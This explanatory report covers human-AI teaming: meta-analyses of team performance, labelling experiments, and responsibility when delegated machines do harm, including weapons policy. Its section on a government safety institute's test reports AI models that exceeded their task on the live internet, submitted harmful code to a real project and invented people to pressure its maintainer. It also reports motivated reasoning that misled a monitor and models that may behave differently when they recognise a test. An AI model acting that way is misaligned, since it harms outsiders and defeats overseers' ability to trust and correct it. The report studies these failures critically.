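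Average results differed between two kinds of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was fake, teams fell short on the second test (g = −0.27). When people created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19). The gain for creative work could have been chance, since it came from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying an idea and the machine filling in routine detail.

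Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

The second test is slightly harsher than it sounds because it uses the observed scores to decide which partner is better. If the two are about equally good, the team has to beat whichever scored higher by chance. The data are also old. Most of the AI systems were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022 and 2023.

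### Why a stronger machine can make human input harmful

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Such a person can change the result only by overruling the machine. Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team beats the machine only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

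c × (1 − a) > s × a

Dividing both sides by s × (1 − a) gives c/s > a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 if the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. A person can therefore improve the results of a less accurate machine but worsen those of a more accurate one, even if their own judgement stays the same.

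Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team's experiments that fit this account. In two tasks, the AI had the same accuracy and people used the same interface:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In every hundred answers, people spoiled four more than they corrected with the reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. The bowel diagnoses that Henrique and Santos analysed follow the same pattern. Doctors who saw the AI's advice were more accurate than doctors alone but less accurate than the AI.

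People correct few of a machine's mistakes if they tend to miss the same things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may rest on the same literature, data or assumptions, in which case the second opinion adds little. By contrast, a searcher who knocks on a door and listens gets evidence that the robot's thermal image does not provide.

The formula also weights every error equally, although missing a victim is far worse than searching an empty room. A department can allow for this by searching a room whenever either partner thinks someone is inside. The person's mistakes can then add false alarms but not misses.

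### Newer evidence on generative AI

AI has changed since the 2024 result, so that result may no longer hold. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using an almost entirely new set of studies. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
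| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second test | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, and the loss on the second test shrinks to −0.20 but does not disappear when the researchers leave out unusual experiments. The gain on the first test may be overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

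Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that measured the AI alone, so most published research on working with generative AI cannot show whether the person added anything. Peer-reviewed experiments also usually test older AI than what is on sale when they are published. Under the override formula, a more accurate machine makes the second test harder to pass, so the newer figure may overstate how well teams perform when they use today's systems for decisions.

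Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of questions correctly by itself, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. But GPT-4o left plenty of mistakes to correct, and the result might not hold for a model that gets nearly everything right.

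How the partners divide the work also seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both tests. The researchers treat this association as a hypothesis for further study because they made many such comparisons and the experiments differed in other ways. The association is consistent with interdependence analysis, which gives each step to whichever partner can do it reliably.

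Feedback may help people learn when to overrule a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people found out how their decisions turned out, and with negative synergy when they did not. This could account for the 2024 finding that explanations made no difference on average. The result is also a reason to run drills, because an instructor can immediately tell people who was in each room.

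### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best-known field experiment is *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

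| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also provided some of what a colleague from another department would contribute. Without AI, technical staff proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used it.

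The experiment passes the first test convincingly for individuals, but for pairs the gain from adding AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The experiment cannot address the second test because it had no condition in which the AI wrote a proposal alone. That omission matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's text in their final proposals.

People still seemed to add value in choosing between ideas. Each participant or pair first produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent in the groups with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a colleague raises objections, while AI tends to affirm what people already think. The groups with AI still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

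The experiment gave a second hint that larger teams do better. Pairs with AI had about a 15 per cent chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent for individuals without AI. But their lead over individuals with AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and their lead over pairs without AI was weaker still.

### What reviews of human-autonomy teams found

Searching a building with a robot requires a closer partnership than asking a chatbot for product ideas. Research on human-autonomy teams aims at this closer kind, in which each side's actions depend on the other's. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) reviewed what such teams might need, drawing mainly on studies of human teams. Teams perform better when their members share an understanding of the task, the equipment and one another. Members of good teams also volunteer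 information before anyone needs it, so they ask each other fewer questions.

Lyons and colleagues expect these findings to apply to machines too, but that is an inference. They cite one direct test of communication, in which people supervised software that planned routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When the software showed the reasons for a proposed route change, people complied twice as often, which helps only if the new routes were better. Their compliance also no longer depended on how much they trusted the software.

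Their example of a successful team is from chess, where novices with a computer can beat masters. Because this compares the team only with human experts, it cannot show whether the team plays better than the computer alone.

Later reviews cast doubt on whether the studies belong together at all. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers and sorted their teams into five types by features such as who leads, how members communicate and how much they depend on each other. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building, while in another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) adds that "team" can also mean a classroom or a clinic's workflow. A finding about communication in a three-member flight crew may not apply to one person who accepts or rejects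 a face match.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, say that earlier work overwhelmingly used single-user chatbots, characters in video games or a hidden person playing the machine. The Army used this last method to collect examples for JUDI. The hidden person brings common sense and fluent language that a machine may lack, so these experiments can show how people treat a partner they believe is a machine, but not how well a team with a real one would perform. The 2026 meta-analysis excluded them for this reason.

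Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google, studied a real agent instead. More than 20 teams at a large technology company added it to their group chats and documents, where it could file bugs, schedule meetings and act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users in June and July 2026. Some valued it highly, and one called it a "lifesaver". But it often lacked the shared understanding that Lyons and colleagues consider essential. It treated old drafts as current policy, tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, and posted a link to a poster before its maker was ready to show it.

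The agent had permission to open the poster but did not recognize that its maker wanted to keep it private for now. Better access controls would only partly prevent this failure of common ground. The interviews cannot show how often such failures occurred or whether the teams got more done overall.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Adding members to a team can make each of them less likely to deal with a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it among bystanders to emergencies in 1968. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of only AI agents.

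In their main task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. All ran on the same Claude model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The two goals conflict. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27:

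(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching cases. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. How a model behaves when working alone therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

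In the sepsis task, this seems to have happened because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it, often because it was outside their part of the job. Accounting statistically for testing, discovery and fixing removed 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, though the behaviour was judged from transcripts by another Claude model that had been given each run's outcome beforehand. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

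The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one agent the job of meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

These results may not carry over to teams that include people. An agent that keeps to its assigned module does so partly because of its training, while a firefighter who sees a danger in someone else's corridor has personal and professional reasons to act. People may also feel more responsible when they work with a machine. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in processing bank loans. Those who worked with an AI rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who worked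 with a person. The effect was small, and people who feel more responsible may not do more checking.

A mixed team can still leave gaps between assignments. If the robot reports on the left side of a corridor and the searcher on the right, each may do its part correctly while nobody notices that neither was assigned the stairwell. A department could try the agents' remedy in a drill by making one firefighter responsible for covering the whole building, then comparing the number of missed spaces with and without that role.

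### The dispute over the word

If responsibility is so easily lost between members of a team, it matters whether people regard a machine as a member. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to robots, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman are among those who object to calling machines teammates. Critics mainly argue that a machine, unlike a team member, has nothing to lose and doesn't answer to the others, and that the word "teammate" encourages people to trust it as they would a colleague.

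People who work with AI agents also make the first argument. One user of the agent that Qadri and colleagues studied said, "it has no agency over you, it can't reject you." Another said, "My teammates are humans." In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers were uneasy about treating a language model as a teammate because this made it unclear who was responsible for errors. They found the teammate idea more useful in brainstorming, where the output is provisional and a person sorts through it anyway.

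Some defenders of the word "teammate" say it describes a design aim, which is to build machines that keep track of a shared goal and help without being asked, as participants in the 2019 workshop wanted. They say it implies nothing about feelings or blame. This is a fair reply to the argument about stakes, since a guide dog can be a teammate without having a professional reputation to protect. It does not answer the argument about trust, because users hear the word without knowing how engineers define it.

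Others defend "teammate" as a description of how people already behave. Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot, which a pilot treats as part of the aircraft's controls, with an autonomous drone flying as the pilot's wingman. The pilot can easily check the autopilot but must believe that the drone will help when needed. They argue that such close dependence brings out the social habits people evolved for cooperating with one another, which can make joint action smoother.

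The evidence on whether "teammate" is the right word is mixed. One team at Google's study site gave its agent a name and female pronouns, while others found its friendliness false. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that people variously approached agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. "Teammate" thus describes how some people behave towards some machines, but this does not establish it as the natural category.

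### Experiments that changed the label

Both sides make claims about the effects of a label, which researchers can test by giving people identical work and describing its source differently. The most direct test is in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. The managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

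Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, who made up 23 per cent of those surveyed. Compared with similar managers who read "AI tool", those who read "AI employee" behaved differently in three ways:

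- Their accuracy score for finding errors fell from 0.44 to about 0.37 out of 1.
- The share who asked for another review rose from 50 to about 72 per cent, although they lost money if the review was unnecessary.
- They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

The human employee's name did not have these effects, so the word "employee" alone does not explain them. The pattern supports the critics. For example, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported one manager's account of a workplace with an agent named Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

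But the support is limited. If the 23 per cent share also held among those who finished, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. The descriptions also differed beyond the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had written the drafts. These managers might reasonably have checked less because ALEX-3 seemed established. The BCG Henderson Institute, where three of the researchers work, says that humanising AI "can" reduce the quality of review, which is true of the subgroup but not of managers on average.

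In the experiment, calling the system an employee also did not increase managers' wish to adopt AI or their willingness to spend time learning it. Enthusiasm was already around 90 per cent among many of them, so there was little room for it to rise.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a second experiment, in which people decided how much to contribute to a group. One member was labelled as either an AI or a person. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. They rated trust and fairness about the same in both cases, but saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. People can evidently cooperate with a machine they don't consider a teammate, which weakens the claim that the word is needed to get the benefits of cooperation.

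Neither experiment tested the word "teammate" on a robot that shares physical work, so the critics' warning about misplaced trust remains plausible but unproven for such robots. A fire department could test it cheaply by introducing the same robot to half its crews as "your new teammate" and to the other half as "a search tool", keeping the rest of the briefing the same, and counting how many of the robot's planted mistakes each half caught.

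## Who is responsible when a delegated machine does harm

Some of the managers who read that an "AI employee" had drafted their documents accepted less personal responsibility for the errors. Those errors hurt nobody, but when a machine's mistake kills someone, a court or an inquiry has to decide who is responsible, and people's impressions of the machine are a poor basis for that decision.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

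Suppose an operator lets the search robot push open closed doors without asking. It opens one, air feeds the fire behind it, and the flames injure the searcher.

Authority is the right to decide or act. The robot had authority because the operator had permitted it to open doors. Responsibility is a duty to make sure something is done properly. The operator was responsible for watching the temperature readings, and the engineers were responsible for making the robot measure a door's heat before pushing. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the result, which includes explaining it, accepting the consequences and putting things right. The fire chief is accountable even if the chief was not there.

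A robot can be given authority, but it cannot be held accountable because it has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. Responsibility and accountability therefore stay with the people who used or made it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists both among the things that delegation transfers, which works for a contractor, whom a client can sue, but not for a robot.

The chief decided to buy the robot, approved its permissions and set how much practice crews would get. Because those decisions led to the harm, the chief must answer for it, even though the chief could neither foresee nor stop it. Navies similarly hold captains accountable when a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep. Blame is narrower than accountability, because most people think someone deserves blame only if they could have known better and acted differently. An inquiry could therefore reasonably find the chief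 accountable but not to blame.

The law already separates liability from fault in some cases. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

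Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would break the usual link between an act and a person to blame. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline it runs:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it well enough and had some control over it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns it picked up from experience, so neither its designers nor its users can foresee or control each thing it does.
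3. Blaming or punishing the machine makes no sense.
4. Some harms will therefore have nobody to blame.

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

The second step is the weakest, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The owner of an aggressive dog knows that it may bite someone, but not whom. Similarly, a company that sells a robot knowing that it sometimes behaves unpredictably puts other people at risk. This reply holds designers responsible, and it is most convincing when the company did not disclose the risk. If the company gave a clear warning and the customer went ahead anyway, much of the responsibility moves to the customer.

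Some writers hold commanders responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon does unjustified harm. A commander decides whether, where and for how long to use it. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that commanders are normally liable for subordinates only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. A commander may therefore be morally responsible for a death even if no criminal court could convict anyone for it.

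A third reply is to hold institutions responsible. Software, equipment and training all contributed to the Patriot battery's downing of the Tornado. The organisations that fielded the system controlled all three, while no single engineer or crew member did. An institution can pay compensation and change its practices, but it cannot go to prison, and blaming it can let careless individuals escape responsibility.

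In practice, blame often falls on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a prosecutor found in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been watching a video and deserved some blame, but Uber's staffing and design had also contributed to the death.

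The gap argument is partly right. If everyone took reasonable care and a machine still caused terrible harm, nobody may deserve blame, as with some accidents that involve no machine. But someone may still have to explain what happened or compensate the victims.

### A delegate without a full specification

Investigators can compare the search robot's brakes with a written requirement. They have much less to judge a general-purpose language model against. Its developers train it to behave well in situations they cannot list in advance, and its users give it tasks the developers never considered. If it does harm, developers and users can each say the other should have prevented it.

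Economists study a version of this as the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate and the person delegating have different motives. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They can still pursue a badly specified objective, or exploit a loophole in it to score well. The search robot would exploit a loophole if its designers rewarded it for each room it reported as searched and it learned to report rooms from the doorway.

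### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of the 122 runs, general-purpose models went beyond this task and took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

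In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real public software project unrelated to the test. It then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Some of the instructions also wrongly put the network the model needed off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with those instructions. A person given an impossible assignment might also bend a rule, but a good employee would say so first. In other runs, the model overstepped even though it had what it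 needed to solve the challenge properly.

In October the institute published a study of why this had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its work so far that the model was reading, inserting up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

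With several statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When left to continue, it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16 statements included. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition was therefore far more effective than the 16 statements, from which the model could have inferred that it should not attack. Disobeying an explicit order in 3 of 25 runs is still a lot, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

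The model's reasoning often contained an excuse. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to details of the training.

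Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between words and actions was clear in three models, all Anthropic's.

On the same day, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier case of its own, but somewhat less of a departure from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

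Anthropic and the institute agree that newer Claude models did much less of this. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but the institute says it cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. In the institute's wider set of 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the better-behaved models considered this far more often. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

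### Who would have answered for the harm

If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged other people's computers, it would have been hard to decide how to divide responsibility between the institute and the developer. The Record reported in August that incidents of this kind had raised questions about liability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic records that tie each agent's actions to an accountable human. Such records would help when nobody knows whose agent did the damage, but in this case everyone knew who had run the test.

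The institute's report offers a partial answer. The institute had not told the models to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. That was a lapse in a specific duty, even though nobody foresaw that a model would invent people to pressure a stranger. Anthropic, for its part, had trained a model that acted against people it had reason to think were real.

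The division of responsibility would be different if the model had been misinformed. In separate incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. More of the responsibility for those incidents falls on whoever set up the tests.

Each incident also changes what people can foresee. The institute could fairly say in July that the extent of the behaviour surprised it, but an organisation that gives a similar model open internet access without live monitoring in 2027 could not. Public incident reports therefore serve partly as a specification for general-purpose models, because they establish which failures a careful user ought to expect.

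### A failure of integrity

On 28 September 2026, two months after the incident, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of similar concerns. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. Neither article says how often this happened, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's release standards than about the size of the problem.

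A robot that misses a person in smoke has failed in competence, and a better camera would help. These models were good at their work, but the steps they would take to finish it showed a failure of integrity, a term Webb and Hunt use for robots to mean keeping to the team's goals and values. UK AISI's own definition of alignment, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), includes respecting the limits a model has been given.

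More competence can make a failure of integrity worse. In the 100 simulated challenges, when Mythos 5 and two other models left an attack unfinished, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do. A more capable model would have got past some of those obstacles. A success rate would not reveal this problem, because it also counts goals reached by a forbidden route.

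Failures of integrity also make accountability harder, because investigators rely on records. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the September incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Investigators who take a machine's own explanation at face value could make the same mistake.

### What this does and doesn't show about robots

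Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges and say they have no evidence about how far the findings extend to other work. Those challenges involve breaking into systems, so a model may treat another break-in as part of the job. The models also ran without safeguards that the public versions have. A robot vacuum cleaner or an F-16's collision-avoidance system has no language model in it and cannot reason its way into an action.

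The findings matter more for a robot that uses a language model to plan. Suppose the fire department tells its robot to search every room and stay out of the stairwell, but the last room is reachable only by the stairs. A robot with poor judgement might get stuck, while one with the fault Mythos 5 showed might decide that the ban was meant for drills, take the stairs and report a complete search. Nobody has shown that search robots do this. A department could test for it cheaply by including an impossible order in its trials and checking whether the robot reports the conflict.

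Physical limits would contain some of the damage. A monitor that brakes the robot near people works regardless of the robot's plan, and a robot without a key cannot open a locked door. But neither limit would stop the robot from sending its operator a false report. In the institute's test, too, harm was avoided largely because a person was alert, and the institute acknowledged that it was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

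### US Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could meet the requirement by choosing the area, time and type of target and letting the weapon select targets within those limits.

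The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. It also calls for training and for realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one.

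The directive places responsibility firmly with commanders, which answers part of Sparrow's argument. But its term "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the directive is a department's internal policy. The department can rewrite it or, in urgent cases, waive the review, and victims gain no right to compensation from it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which excludes software that only suggests targets to people.

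### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires high-risk civilian systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under another article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

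High-risk uses include software that ranks emergency calls for dispatch. Whether a search robot counts as high-risk depends on its design and which product-safety laws apply to it.

Article 14 requires designers to build in oversight, which fits the evidence on interfaces and late warnings. Its remedy for automation bias, making overseers aware of it, is less convincing, because the survey of developers who use coding agents suggested that awareness alone is a weak defence. A supplier could put a paragraph on automation bias in the manual and claim to have complied. A regulator would get better evidence from drills that test whether overseers catch planted errors.

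Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would not change the requirements of Article 14.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia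 has also resisted binding rules.

The definition the experts choose will matter as much as the text's legal force. If the rules cover only weapons that select targets without a person, they will exclude systems in which a person approves a machine's suggestions.

### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows why that matters. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-based military targeting system from the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at the school. These facts come from Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

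The cause is not established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

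Different people would have to answer for the strike under each explanation. If the intelligence was out of date, those who maintained the target records would have to answer first. If someone ignored a warning, whoever received it would have to answer. If staff relied too much on the software, so would they and the commanders who set the pace and the number of reviewers. Palantir would have to answer for a fault in the software. Several of these explanations could be true together, and outsiders cannot divide the responsibility until the findings are public. The armed force that carried out the strike is accountable in any case, because it chose the target and the tools.

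Human approval settles who had the authority to strike, but shows little about how well anyone could judge the target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war began, so the actual time per target could be much longer. An inquiry would need to establish how long reviewers spent on the school, what they could see, and how often they rejected a suggestion.

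On the reported facts, a person made the final decision to strike, so Maven would not count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The EU AI Act does not cover military systems, and the UN text does not exist yet. The law of war still applied, including the duty to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, but it has no specific standard for how much a person may rely on software when doing so.

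### Safety standards and the human-machine team

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School argue that engineering standards have a similar gap. *Beyond Human Error*, a short project description from the school's robotics consortium, CRUSER, notes that commanders remain responsible for what their machines do. It says commanders will avoid even very capable machines if they cannot tell what they would be answering for. The researchers therefore want clear lines of responsibility for the behaviour of both the machine and the whole team, and say that current assurance methods are inadequate.

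MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, requires engineers to rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and an official of suitable rank to accept whatever risk remains. For software, the required checking depends on how much control the software has and how bad a failure could be. This approach suits a part that fails in a known way at a known rate, but it is a poor fit for harm that arises between partners who each did what their designers or trainers expected, as when a robot passes on a doubtful report and a busy operator accepts it.

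Collins Aerospace's contracts for a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot linked the safety properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, though only for a narrow job with written requirements. CRUSER's claim that no current method does this, particularly for human-machine teams, is therefore too strong, but nobody has done it for a general-purpose model.

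The project aims to influence the standard's next version and the guidance for approvals under Directive 3000.09. One useful change would be to extend the existing sign-off to cover the people in the team. If the safety case for a search robot assumes that its operator answers an alarm within five seconds, a named official would have to see measurements of how often tired operators take ten seconds, and accept that risk in writing before the robot goes into a building.
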